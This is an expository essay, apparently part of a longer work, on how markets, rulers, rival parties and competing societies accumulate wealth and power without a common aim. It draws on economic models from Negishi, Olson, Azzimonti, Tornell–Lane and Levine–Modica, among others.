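In a market, nobody has to choose a saving plan for everyone. Suppose the patient and impatient members each own half of a stock of wealth and, as in the model of the fund, gain the same benefit from every doubling of their consumption. The patient member then consumes 10% of their own wealth each period, and the impatient member consumes 50%. Each keeps to their original plan, so the reversals disappear.

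The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that the outcome of a competitive market is the one a single planner would choose to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The result assumes that people take prices as given, value each further unit of consumption less than the one before, and can trade goods at every date. People who own more receive more weight. Millner and Heal calculate the one set of weights that matches each division of property in their model. When the patient and impatient members own equal wealth, the same calculation gives the patient member an initial weight of one-sixth and the impatient member five-sixths. The impatient member's weight is larger because that member wants to consume early. The patient member's share of total consumption rises from 17% at first to 54% after three periods and 99% after ten.

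This resembles Harsanyi's collective utility function, but the market's weights come from property, and no one chooses them on behalf of the society. If a government moved wealth from one member to the other, the imaginary planner's goals would change even though neither member's goals had. Describing the market as an agent can therefore summarise what happens under one distribution of property but give wrong predictions about another.

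Negishi's result also assumes that nobody is harmed by what others buy. This may be roughly true when factions' ends merely differ, but not when they are opposed. The faction that pays for border guards and the one that pays for guides could both gain if both spent less, so no planner who gave weight to both would choose the market outcome. Trade can therefore make such factions richer without making them behave like one agent.

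### Why there is usually no representative saver

In a stronger kind of agreement, a market would behave like a single agent however wealth was divided among people. The economist William Gorman found the condition for this in 1953. At given prices, everyone, rich or poor, must divide an additional unit of income among goods in the same way. Total demand then depends only on total income, so an economist can treat the community as one consumer.

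Differences in patience violate this condition. If each member earns an additional 100 units, the patient one consumes 10 of them now and the impatient one consumes 50. At unchanged prices, moving 100 units from the patient member to the impatient one would therefore raise current consumption by 40 without changing total wealth. To predict the society's saving, we have to know who owns the wealth as well as how much there is.

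*The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv) sets even stricter requirements, because the representative agent must have preferences of the same form as the people it represents. That is possible only if, among other things, each person's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a tenth loaf of bread is worth as much to them as the first.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that a market made up of perfectly rational people can respond to prices in ways that no single rational consumer would. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, and prices are not close to zero, such people can produce almost any pattern of total demand. The pattern only has to change without jumps, depend on relative prices alone, and keep the value of what people want to buy equal to the value of what they want to sell.

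This is consistent with Negishi's result. We can find a set of weights for each market outcome, but when prices change, some people become richer and others poorer, so the weights change too. Like Arrow's theorem, the result of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu is about what can happen, and it does not show that real markets often behave strangely.

Economists often model a group of consumers or firms as one "representative" individual. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified even when everyone in the group is rational, and that the resulting conclusions are "usually misleading and often wrong". According to *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, a representative consumer can predict demand correctly and still prefer one situation to another when every real consumer has the opposite preference. But the known examples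 are fragile, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

Kirman's objection implies that steady growth in a divided society's wealth is weak evidence that the society has an aim. An economist could fit a model of a single patient saver to the figures, just as Dennett's lecturer could attribute to his lectern a desire to stay put. The model would also have to predict something more, such as how saving changes when wealth moves between members, and it fails to do this when members differ in patience.

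### Who ends up with the capital

The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people differ in patience, the most patient will eventually own all the capital. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In Becker's model, as Pakhnin describes it, households earn wages and can save but cannot borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

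This happens because a household keeps its wealth constant only if the return makes up for the wait. With a discount factor of $\beta$, the required return $r$ satisfies

$$\beta(1+r)=1.$$

A household with a factor of 0.9 needs a return of 11%, while one with a factor of 0.5 needs 100%. If capital earns more than 11%, the patient household saves more. As capital becomes more plentiful, its return falls, and the patient household stops adding to its savings when the return reaches 11%. By then the impatient household has spent all its savings, because it needs a much higher return.

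The long-run capital stock therefore depends on the patience of the most patient household. Replacing that household with one with a discount factor of 0.95 would lower the required return to 5% and lead to more capital, even if everyone else were as impatient as before. We could predict the steady-state stock by imagining that a single agent with this household's patience owned the whole economy. But the households have no common plan, and this imagined agent reflects almost none of their aims. Becker's result shows that a society can accumulate capital, up to a limit, without collective agency. The other households may still benefit, because workers usually earn higher wages when they have more capital to work with.

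If households can borrow freely, the less patient ones do worse. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that they consume more at first and then spend an ever larger part of their income repaying their debts, so their consumption falls towards zero. Pakhnin notes that even a tiny difference in patience produces this outcome, and that it is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no change would benefit one household without harming another.

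But a tiny difference would take a long time to do so. Suppose two people have yearly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 and the same kind of utility function as before. The ratio of the more patient person's consumption to the other's grows by about 1.1% a year, so it takes about 218 years to increase tenfold. By then both people would have died, and their heirs might have different attitudes to saving. Taxes, wars and divided inheritances could also interrupt the process many times. These models probably describe a tendency in real economies better than they describe where wealth will end up.

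Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the analysis in 2006 to traders who may also be wrong about the future. They assumed that total output stays within fixed limits and that traders can insure against, or bet on, every possible event. For repeated events with constant probabilities, such as tosses of the same coin, a trader's long-run prospects depend on

$$\ln\beta_i-I_i,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor and $I_i$ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. A trader with a lower score than somebody else eventually has almost nothing to consume.

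For example, suppose one trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and knows that a coin is fair, while another believes it lands heads 60% of the time. The second trader's mistake subtracts 0.020 from their score. That trader loses out in the long run with a factor of 0.97, but wins with a factor of 0.99 because the extra patience makes up for the mistake. If traders cannot insure against every event, accurate beliefs may not help them survive. Someone who is too optimistic about investments may save more than a trader with accurate beliefs and end up richer.

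The score does not depend on what the traders want wealth for. Someone saving for an observatory and someone saving for an opera house do equally well if they are equally patient and equally accurate. Over time, wealth moves to people who are willing to wait for its benefits, and impatient members lose their influence over what the society saves. The society may then seem to have come to value resources for the sake of the future, even though its original members could have kept the goals they started with. Selection among whole societies need not favour the same qualities as this selection among traders within one economy.

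All these market results assume that property is secure. In Becker's steady state, a large majority may own no capital, and in a democracy they could vote to tax it heavily or take it. If the patient household expects this, it has less reason to save, and the society may never build up the capital the model predicts.

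## Rulers and parties that may lose power

The threat to the patient household's savings comes from whoever holds the power to tax. How much a society accumulates therefore depends partly on who holds that power and how long they expect to keep it.

### A bandit who settles down

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why. A bandit who passes through a village once has no reason to leave anything behind, but one who stays and keeps other thieves away gains more by taking only part of each harvest, because the villagers then have a reason to plant the next one. He will also pay for public goods, such as a police force, if they add enough to the income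 he can tax. Olson called such a ruler a *stationary bandit* and compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

Martin McGuire and Olson turned this idea into a mathematical model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate. Output $Y$ rises with spending on public goods, $G$. It falls as the tax rate, $T$, rises, because people produce less when they keep less of what they earn. The autocrat chooses $T$ and $G$ to maximise the revenue he has left after paying for the public goods:

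$$TY-G.$$

He raises the tax rate until a further increase would bring in no more revenue, and he spends on public goods until the last unit of spending brings in one more unit of tax. If he takes a third of output, he stops when another unit of spending would add three units to output. Society would gain from more public goods, but he would not. Azfar and McGuire call this spending "strictly instrumental" because he provides public goods only to increase his revenue.

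A ruling group whose members also work and trade has more to lose from high taxes, because these reduce its own earnings. Suppose output is $80\sqrt{G}(1-T)$, an invented formula that fits the model. The rulers then do best with the following choices:

| Rulers | Tax rate | Public goods | Output | Tax the rulers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat with no market income | 50% | 100 | 400 | 100 |
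| A group earning 20% of market income | 37.5% | 156 | 625 | 78 |
| A group earning a third of market income | 25% | 225 | 900 | 0 |
| The whole population | 25% | 225 | 900 | 0 |

The group that earns a third of market income does best by keeping no tax for itself, and it makes the same choices as a government acting for everybody. McGuire and Olson say such a group has a *super-encompassing interest*. It doesn't have to care about other citizens or share their goals. But the model includes only public goods that raise everyone's income, and leaves out disputes over which ones to provide.

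By the same reasoning, narrow groups have much less reason to limit the harm they do to society. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. Such a lobby has reason to keep pursuing transfers until society loses at least 100 units for each unit the lobby gains.

Citizens cannot easily provide the public goods that an autocrat leaves out. Azfar and McGuire imagine that he lets a democratic local government raise extra taxes to pay for more of them. In their example, one more percentage point of tax would raise about 4 units, and spending them on public goods would add about 8 to output. But the higher tax rate would also reduce output by about 8. Citizens would pay 4 more without earning any more, so the local government does best not to raise the extra tax.

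### Whose goals the growth serves

The stationary bandit treats resources as Bostrom's thesis predicts. More revenue helps him with almost anything he wants, and he stops investing in his territory when further investment would no longer add to his revenue. But he is one person, so he has no conflicting goals to combine. His subjects' goals affect his choices only through how much they produce and how much tax he can collect. The ruler is the agent that accumulates resources, and the society is more like his property. Olson thought that the greatest burden of autocracy came from rulers' desire for military power, international prestige and larger domains, rather than from their palaces.

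In *Power and Privilege* (1966), the sociologist Gerhard Lenski argued more broadly that societies direct their coordinated actions towards two basic goals: preserving the existing political order, and maximising production and the resources it depends on. He counted these as the society's goals even if they harmed most of its members. Where a dominant class directs a society's efforts, he therefore treated that class's goals as the society's. He thought preserving the political order takes priority in societies where a few people monopolise power.

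*Gerhard Lenski in his own Words* describes the parts of a society as far more independent than those of most organisms or machines, and never completely subordinated to the needs of the whole. Even so, Lenski's definition makes it too easy to conclude that a society has a purpose. If a new class took power and spent the grain reserves on temples, Lenski could say that the society's goals had changed, but we would predict the change better by asking what the new rulers wanted.

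Even the rulers may not be a single agent, since an autocrat needs generals and tax collectors, who have their own goals. In *The maximizing state*, Anthony de Jasay recalls that critics of his 1985 book *The State* accused him of anthropomorphism for overlooking such conflicts.

In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that real stationary bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, did not behave like profit-maximising firms. This is a serious problem for predictions about any particular ruler. Lenski's two goals suggest one reason a ruler might not maximise revenue. Growth can enrich people who could overthrow him, so he may prefer a poorer country that he is sure to control.

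A democratic majority can also behave like Olson's autocrat. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on classical Athens, argues that bargaining between politicians and the poor majority led the city to maximise its revenue, as far as the bargaining power of the rich and the difficulty of collecting taxes allowed.

### Rulers who expect to fall

A stationary bandit protects property only while he expects to stay. Suppose a farm worth 100 units pays 5 units a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to keep power for less than 20 years gains by seizing the farm and selling it. Olson points out that a ruler with no reason to think about the future has the incentives of a roving bandit. Subjects who foresee seizure will invest less even if the ruler promises to respect their property, because no court can make him keep his promise. Olson thinks subjects had good reason to mean it when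 they said "long live the king", and that dynasties helped because a king who cares about his heirs looks beyond his own death.

The danger of losing power makes a ruler value future revenue less, much as impatience does. Suppose a patient ruler would value a unit of next year's revenue at 0.95 units today if he were sure to collect it. If he has only an 80% chance of still being in power to collect it, he will value it at 0.76 units.

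The political scientist Margaret Levi developed a similar theory in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). Monson (2007) explains in *Rule and Revenue in Egypt and Rome* that Levi's rulers try to maximise their revenue, but have limited bargaining power and struggle to measure and collect what people owe. Levi predicted that rulers would impose more predatory taxes when their future was uncertain, and applied the theory to ancient Rome.

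The civil wars of the late Roman Republic fit this prediction. After the murder of Julius Caesar in 44 BC, Cassius and Brutus supposedly took ten years of taxes from the province of Asia in a single year, and Mark Antony then took another nine years' worth. After Augustus won the wars and established a stable regime, private contractors probably lost the right to collect most direct taxes. Most scholars seem to think the provinces then paid less, though there is little evidence.

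Monson finds better evidence in Egypt, where tax documents survive on papyrus and pottery. In the second and first centuries BC, the Ptolemaic kings faced a major revolt or civil war at least once a generation. Rome annexed the country in 30 BC, and Monson argues that its early emperors lowered the tax burden. Monson thinks instability mainly caused the heavy Ptolemaic taxes, but the taxes may have caused the revolts, and Monson accepts that unrest and predation could make each other worse. Egypt is only a partly independent test of Levi's theory, because the same Roman settlement brought stability to Egypt and the other provinces.

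### What an incumbent leaves for its successor

Elections make the loss of power routine. Suppose one party wants observatories, the other wants opera houses, and a government has 100 units to spend over two terms. A party gains the same benefit from every doubling of spending on its own project, and nothing from the other party's. If the incumbent has a probability $p$ of winning the next election, it does best to spend

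$$\frac{100}{1+p}$$

in its first term. It spends 50 if it is certain to win, 67 if it has an even chance, and 80 if its chance is one in four. Neither party is impatient, and both would like to have more money in the second term if they were in office. If the parties' goals were opposed, the incumbent would have reason to leave even less, because its successor would use the money against it.

The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini used this kind of reasoning in 1990 to explain government debt. A majority in power cannot control what a later majority will do, so it borrows and leaves the repayments to whoever governs next. Everyone may agree that the country borrows too much, but each government still has a reason to borrow more.

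Parties can also use debt to influence each other when they want the same public services but disagree about how much to spend. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, considered a conservative government that knows a bigger spender will replace it. Debt leaves the successor with less to spend, so public spending ends up between the levels the two governments would choose if each ruled permanently. If the conservatives are more stubborn than their successors, in a sense the model defines, they borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in power.

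Private savers respond to political uncertainty too. *External Debt, Capital Flight, and Political Risk*, by Alesina and Tabellini, models a country where governments with conflicting goals alternate at random. Citizens don't know how the next government will tax them, so they move their money abroad and invest little at home, while the current government borrows from foreigners. The citizens may keep accumulating wealth, but much of it will be abroad.

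However, short terms of office need not stop a democracy from accumulating wealth. Olson admits that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats, but argues that a secure democracy has courts that protect property and contracts whoever wins the election. Its citizens set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected the next government to seize the money. Private wealth can then keep accumulating even if each government leaves a deficit.

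In *Ideological polarization and government debt*, Melki and Pickering propose that polarisation can even reduce debt. If politicians borrow partly to win votes, and voters with strong ideological views are harder to win over this way, then a more polarised electorate gives politicians less reason to borrow.

### Four effects on private investment

Azzimonti (2009), in *Barriers to investment in polarized societies*, extends the argument from public debt to private capital. Her model country has a northern and a southern region of equal size, and each has its own party. People in both regions have the same taste for private consumption, but they value only the public goods in their own region. The winning party taxes investment and spends the revenue on its own region. Four effects determine how much it taxes:

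- *Lack of commitment.* People decide how much to invest partly by guessing future taxes. An incumbent ignores the harm that expecting its tax did to earlier investment, so it taxes more than it would have promised to in advance. This would happen even if everyone wanted the same public goods.
- *Disagreement.* Both regions pay the tax, but only the incumbent's region gets the benefits. The incumbent therefore spends too much, and a permanent dictator from one region would do so too.
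- *Turnover.* If the incumbent loses, its successor will spend the revenue on the other region. The incumbent therefore worries less about reducing future capital and may even want its successor to have less.
- *Return to power.* A party that expects to govern again must consider how its taxes will affect the opposition's policy and later investment. This may partly offset the effect of turnover.

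Azzimonti solves a simple version exactly. If capital earns a third of output and people value a unit of benefit in the next period at 0.9 units today, her formula gives the following levels of investment as a share of output:

| Weight people give to local public goods | Incumbent certain to stay | Incumbent with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| 0.50 | 13.8% | 11.7% |

Turnover reduces investment by 0.3 percentage points when people care little about local public goods, and by 2.1 points when they care a lot. Azzimonti measures polarisation by how much people care about these goods. This makes the difference between the rows hard to interpret, because people who care more about them disagree more but also want more public spending. Even a benevolent planner who had to tax investment would accept lower investment in such a society. The difference between the columns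 is a cleaner measure of the effect of fearing the loss of office.

A permanent dictator would give this country more capital and output than competing parties would, but one region would never receive its public goods, so the country would not necessarily be better off. The results can reverse if capital lasts a very long time and people strongly prefer steady consumption. Governments then tax investment too little, and polarisation and turnover lower the tax further. Azzimonti considers these assumptions less realistic.

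To test the model, she compared democracies, using survey answers about the role of government to measure polarisation. She measured barriers to investment by the price of investment goods relative to consumption goods in the 1980s. This relative price was 0.18 higher where polarisation was one standard deviation higher, and 0.14 lower where political stability was one standard deviation higher. Polarisation and stability together accounted for about 37% of the variation between countries.

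These estimates are weak evidence for the model. The sample is small because it includes only democracies with suitable survey data. A comparison of countries at one time also cannot show what caused the differences between them. Polarised countries tend to be unstable, so the effects of polarisation and instability are hard to separate. When Azzimonti allowed the effect of polarisation to depend on stability, only the coefficient on polarisation itself remained statistically significant. She also notes that Hsieh and Klenow attribute the high relative price of investment in poor countries to inefficient production of investment goods rather than to taxes or other barriers.

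*The Politics of FDI Expropriation* (Azzimonti, 2016) used more data, covering 145 countries from 1984 to 2014. Foreign investors faced a higher risk of expropriation, late payment or limits on taking out their profits in countries that were unstable or divided into many groups. Countries with higher risk typically received less foreign investment. These are still correlations, but the risk measure is closer to what governments do to investors.

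In the accompanying model, each group in power can take resources from foreign firms and give them to its own members. Adding groups usually does more harm than making incumbents less secure, because it reduces both each group's share of the benefits of growth and its chance of staying in power. In one special case, turnover makes no difference to how much governments take. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski reached the opposite conclusion from Azzimonti, finding that more persistent power typically makes outcomes worse. Azzimonti attributes the disagreement to how groups can respond to broken agreements. In her model, they respond only to the current amount of capital, while in the other model they can sustain a bargain because breaking it would have consequences later.

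Conflict between parties can also prevent policies that would discourage investment. *Partisan Conflict, News, and Investors' Expectations* (Azzimonti, 2019) models American politicians who all want to prevent economic crises but disagree about taxes. Partisan conflict makes any law harder to pass, so crises and unchanged tax rates both become more likely. If investors fear a tax rise more than a crisis, deadlock can encourage them to invest. Azzimonti's earlier work found that American investment tended to be lower when newspapers reported more partisan conflict, which suggests that the harm usually outweighs this benefit.

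### When turnover encourages investment

In the models of observatories and regional public goods, the incumbent gets nothing from its successor's spending. *Irreversibility, Complementarity, and the Dynamics of Public Good Provision* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies two parties that want the same public good but value it differently. The incumbent pays for the good and can also invest in technology that makes it cheaper to provide later. For example, a government might fund solar panel research so that later governments can subsidise clean energy more cheaply.

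Turnover then has two opposite effects on investment. The *technology effect* encourages investment, because better technology makes the next government provide more of the good, so a party that expects to lose power can invest to influence its successor. The *resource effect* discourages investment, because technology that is still useful in the next period saves the successor money, and a party that expects to lose power gains less from that saving. The technology effect dominates when technology wears out quickly, because little is left to save the successor money. If polarisation is also low, more frequent turnover leads to more investment and more of the public good.

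When polarisation is high, the result depends on whether a government can undo its predecessor's investment. Suppose the party that values the good more wants a technology stock of 100 units, and 30% of it wears out each period. If the other party then takes power, it inherits 70. If it wants 80, it adds 10, whether or not it could sell any of the stock. If it wants only 50, it would like to sell 20, but it has to keep all 70 when the investment is irreversible, for example because the money has gone into research.

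When investment is irreversible, the party that values the public good more has an additional reason to invest, because its opponents cannot get rid of what it builds. Chen and colleagues find that both parties then provide more of the good than they would if investment were reversible. When power changes hands often and polarisation gradually increases, the expected technology stock first falls, then jumps at the point where the other party would start selling. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the Biden administration emphasised infrastructure and technology in its environmental policy. The Trump administration had removed many environmental regulations but extended tax credits for renewable energy.

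This result complicates the idea that conflicting factions converge on the most useful resources. Bostrom's single agent wants flexible resources because it can use them for almost any goal. For the same reason, a party that may lose power has reason not to leave them to its rivals. It would rather leave a half-built observatory than a budget surplus that its rivals could spend on an opera house. Political competition can therefore lead a society to accumulate specialised assets while running down its general reserves.

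### Why a windfall can slow growth

Groups can also share power instead of taking turns. The economists Aaron Tornell and Philip Lane studied this case in *The Voracity Effect* (1999). In a simplified version of their model, $n$ powerful groups can each use the government's budget to take from a shared stock of capital, which earns an annual return of $a$. Each group can also keep wealth where the others cannot reach it, such as in a foreign bank account, but that wealth earns a lower return, $b$.

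If each group takes a fraction $x$ of the shared stock every year, a group that leaves a unit there earns $a$ but loses $(n-1)x$ to the others. In equilibrium, the groups take just enough to make the shared stock no better than the safe account:

$$a-(n-1)x=b.$$

After all $n$ groups have taken their part, the shared stock grows at a rate of

$$a-nx=b-\frac{a-b}{n-1}.$$

Suppose three groups share an economy that returns 10% a year, while money held abroad returns 6%. Each group takes 2% of the shared stock a year, so the stock grows by 4%. If a lasting rise in the country's export prices raises the return on the shared stock to 12%, each group takes 3%, and the stock grows by only 3%. Growth slows because the return rises by two percentage points while the groups' combined take rises by three.

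Tornell and Lane called this disproportionate response the *voracity effect*. Each group treats money as useful for its own ends and responds sensibly to what the others do, yet the economy grows more slowly when it becomes more productive. A single group in control would avoid this problem because no rivals could take what it left behind. The effect is weaker when there are many groups. With 11, for example, the same increase in the return would reduce growth by only 0.2 percentage points. Rules that keep groups from reaching the common budget would also weaken it.

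### Investing in the power to tax

A government cannot save or build much if it cannot collect taxes. Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treat the ability to tax as something governments have to invest in, for example by training inspectors and keeping land registers. In *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011), they model why some governments make this investment and others do not.

The country has two groups of equal size, and one of them governs. With probability $\phi$, the next period brings a strong common need, such as defence, and a unit of tax revenue is then worth $v$ to members of both groups. Otherwise, the government may give the money to its own supporters, but the constitution requires a share $\theta$ of these transfers, at most one-half, to go to the opposition. Power changes hands with probability $\gamma$. To the present rulers, the expected value of a unit of future revenue is

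$$\phi v+(1-\phi)\,2\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\theta)+\gamma\theta\big].$$

The 2 appears because everyone pays the tax, but each transfer goes to only half the population. The rulers' own supporters also pay, so greater taxing power is worth building only if this value exceeds 1 by enough to justify the cost of the inspectors and registers.

If the constitution protects the opposition well enough, the rulers will prefer ordinary public goods to transfers even when there is no strong common need. Suppose a unit spent on such goods is worth 1.2, and a strong common need makes it worth 3:

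| Chance of a strong common need | Chance of losing power | Opposition's share of transfers | Value of a unit of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 1.63 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 40% | 80% | 10% | 1.51 |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 1.38 |

The rulers in the first row invest because they expect to stay in power and use the revenue for their own supporters. Besley and Persson call this a *redistributive state*. In the second row, the rulers expect their opponents to use the taxing power against them, so they don't build it, and the country becomes a *weak state*. In the third row, a greater chance of a common need gives the rulers a reason to invest again. In the last row, the constitution makes transfers to supporters unattractive, so the revenue pays for public goods whoever wins. This is a *common-interest state*, and its rulers have the same incentive to invest even if they are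 almost certain to lose power.

The common-interest state comes closest to a society that accumulates a general-purpose resource on behalf of people with conflicting goals. Its members can disagree about almost everything, as long as each side can trust the other not to keep the revenue for itself. Daron Acemoglu describes a similar "consensually-strong state", in which citizens have significant control over the government and accept high taxes if it invests enough of the money in public goods. He thinks rich democracies fit this description best.

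### Divided societies and growth

The best-known evidence that division slows growth comes from a 1997 paper on Africa by William Easterly and Ross Levine. They found that countries with more ethnic and linguistic groups had lower incomes and grew more slowly. They measured division with an index of *fractionalisation*, the probability that two randomly chosen people in a country belong to different groups.

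Division into many groups is different from division into two large camps. A country with two equal groups has a fractionalisation of 0.5, and a country with ten equal groups has 0.9. José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol used an index of *polarisation* that is highest when there are two equal groups, and it gives the first country 1 and the second 0.36. As Azzimonti reports, their 2005 study found that fractionalisation reduced growth directly, while polarisation reduced it indirectly, through lower investment and higher government consumption. This agrees with Azzimonti's model, in which rival groups overspend and discourage investment.

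Other studies measure instability or disagreement more directly. According to Azzimonti's review, Alesina and colleagues found that instability reduced growth in a sample of 113 countries between 1950 and 1982, and Lindqvist and Östling found that countries with more polarised political opinions were poorer. In *Perils of Polarization*, Frye (2002) studied 25 postcommunist countries. In the polarised countries, former communists favoured gradual reform and anticommunists favoured rapid market reform, but neither side could impose its policy. Frye blames the resulting struggle for incoherent policy and slow growth.

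It is hard to tell from such comparisons what causes what. Slow growth can lead voters to replace governments and can worsen conflict between groups, so instability may be a result of poverty as well as a cause. Colonial rule, wars and geography may have affected both a country's ethnic divisions and its later income. People can also change which group they identify with, especially when political parties offer them jobs or protection for doing so. The postcommunist countries were all going through an economic collapse, and a severe collapse could itself have polarised their politics.

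Ethnic diversity is also a poor measure of conflicting final goals. Two groups may speak different languages but want the same roads, or share a language and religion but disagree about who should own the land. Surveys of political opinion come closer to measuring what the models describe, but they cover fewer countries, and people who disagree about policy may still want the same results.

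## Competition between societies

A government that empties the treasury to keep the money from its political rivals leaves the country weaker against its neighbours. If weak countries tend to lose their land to strong ones, the societies left after a few centuries will be those whose institutions kept more for soldiers, walls and ships. Accumulation could then become common even if no society chose it.

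### The parable of the tribes

Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, imagined a group of tribes living within reach of one another. If they all choose peace, they can all live in peace. But if one of them is strong and wants to expand, each of the others faces one of four fates:

- *Destruction:* the aggressor kills the tribe's people and takes their land.
- *Transformation:* the aggressor conquers the tribe and remakes it to serve its own purposes.
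- *Withdrawal:* the tribe flees to a place that the aggressor can't reach or doesn't want, and the aggressor takes the land it left.
- *Imitation:* the tribe stays independent by becoming powerful too.

Whatever happens to each tribe, the region ends up full of societies organised for power. One aggressor is enough to start this because, as Schmookler put it, "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power". Withdrawing only delays the outcome, because better transport and growing populations lead aggressors to remote places, as when the British Empire reached Australia.

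Schmookler observed that wars between industrial countries had changed the losers' cultures fairly little. He expected the greatest changes where the victor won because its culture was better at generating power. If he was right, conquest spreads the institutions that help win wars more reliably than it spreads the rest of the victor's way of life.

In *Tribal Conflict*, Schmookler and Brian Thomas argued about whether Gandhi refutes the parable. Thomas thought he does, but shared Schmookler's doubt that non-cooperation could have saved Native Americans from settlers who wanted their land. The difference is probably that Britain needed Indians to work and pay taxes, so it suffered when they refused, whereas settlers who wanted empty land needed nobody's cooperation. Independent India then built a large army and nuclear weapons, which fits the parable better than Gandhi's campaign does.

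### War, states and security

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave a more detailed account of how war changes a society from within, which he summarized in 1975 as "war made the state, and the state made war". A European ruler who wanted to fight needed soldiers, food and weapons, and revenue to pay for them. To collect it, he needed assessors, record-keepers and courts, and he had to disarm powerful subjects who might resist. These officials and their taxes often outlasted the war and made the next one easier to fight. Tilly stressed that rulers rarely set out to build the states that resulted. Permanent treasuries and bureaucracies were largely a by-product of their efforts to win wars.

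The rulers Tilly describes had goals and reasoned about how to achieve them, as Olson's stationary bandit did. But nobody planned the accumulation of state power across Europe, and much of it happened because less successful rulers lost their territories. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

Some scholars of international relations treat the state as a single actor and leave out its internal politics. In 1979, Kenneth Waltz described a world with no authority above the states, where each has to protect itself and wants at least to survive. Waltz knew that real governments contain quarrelling ministries and parties, but he thought competition between states explained broad patterns in their behaviour. He did not need to assume that every state acts rationally, because if some states do well, others will either copy them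 or fall behind. In 2001, John Mearsheimer did assume that great powers act rationally. He argued that they try to gain power at each other's expense because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions.

In both theories, states want power mainly to survive, but the theories differ on when states should stop gathering it. Waltz thought that a state that becomes too strong frightens others into allying against it, so more power can make it less safe. Mearsheimer thought that a great power is safest when it dominates its region, and that until then it should take any good opportunity to become stronger.

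Treating a divided state as one actor works best when every faction would lose from foreign conquest. We can then predict much of the state's defence policy from the threats it faces, without knowing who is in office. This approach works badly when factions fear each other more than they fear foreigners. Thucydides wrote that during the Peloponnesian War, democratic leaders in Greek cities called in the Athenians and oligarchs called in the Spartans. Each side sought resources for its own ends, at the expense of the city's independence.

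### A model of conquest

Conflict does not obviously favour societies that accumulate, since a rich society might be a tempting target or spend its wealth on comfort. The economists Levine and Modica (2013), in *Anti-Malthus*, built a model to work out which societies would last. It has five parts:

1. *Land.* The world consists of many identical plots. In each period, the people on a plot decide how to work, consume, raise children and govern themselves. They care only about what happens on their own plot in that period.
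2. *Institutions.* An arrangement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else carried on as before. Many different arrangements can be self-enforcing, because people can shun anyone who breaks the local rules.
3. *Societies.* Plots with compatible arrangements can join together and pool their strength. Some societies are expansionary and try to spread, by conquest, conversion or other means, while others keep to themselves.
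4. *Conflict.* In each period, at most one plot has its arrangement disrupted. A society is less likely to lose a plot if it is strong compared with its rivals.
5. *Recovery.* People on a disrupted plot try different ways of living until they settle on a self-enforcing arrangement. If they do not join a strong expansionary neighbour, it is likely to disrupt them again.

A society can be disrupted without being annexed. Levine and Modica think that raiders such as Alexander the Great and Tamerlane often broke up existing societies without founding durable ones, so the societies that won in the long run were those that could withstand disruption and recover lost land.

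Rare disruptions are essential to the model. Levine and Modica use a small number $\varepsilon$ to separate rare events from common ones. An event with *resistance* $r$ has a probability of roughly $\varepsilon^r$. When $r$ is zero, the event happens fairly often, and when $r$ is positive, it becomes rarer as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. If the easiest way to overthrow a society has a total resistance of $R$, the society lasts for a time roughly proportional to

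$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^R.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, raising $R$ from 2 to 3 makes the society last about a hundred times as long. Small differences in strength can therefore produce large differences in how much of history a society occupies.

To see why strength raises $R$, suppose there are 100 plots and one expansionary society holds them all. An invader can gain ground only through rare accidents until its total strength equals the incumbent's, after which it can advance easily. If each of the incumbent's plots has a strength of 100 and each of the invader's has 50, the invader needs 67 plots to match the incumbent. With the strengths reversed, it needs only 34. The accidents also have to happen close together, because the incumbent soon retakes isolated losses. Even a strong society can lose its land one plot at a time if it never tries to retake it.

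Levine and Modica prove that if there are enough plots of land and disruptions are rare enough, a single expansionary society holds every plot nearly all the time. It is the strongest society that is both expansionary and self-enforcing. It can still fall, and a long period of turmoil may follow, but weaker successors do not last as long.

In the theorem, a society that allows several kinds of institution is only as strong as the weakest kind it allows. If its plots can have a strength of either 100 or 60, they might at some point all have a strength of 60, and the society would then be easiest to overthrow.

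### The society with the most to spare

The theorem takes strength as given. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, Levine and Modica (2012) equate it with *free resources*, the output left for attack or defence after subsistence, incentives to work, transfers and elite consumption. A large population of starving farmers has few free resources because nobody can stop farming to fight, and so does a handful of rich people, because there are so few of them.

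Suppose that $z$ people on a plot produce $20\sqrt z$ units, and each needs one unit to live. If there are no other claims on output, free resources are

$$F(z)=20\sqrt z-z.$$

An additional person adds $10/\sqrt z$ to output and uses up one unit, so free resources are greatest when $10/\sqrt z=1$, which gives a population of 100:

| People | Output | Output per person | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
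| 1 | 20 | 20.0 | 19 |
| 25 | 100 | 4.0 | 75 |
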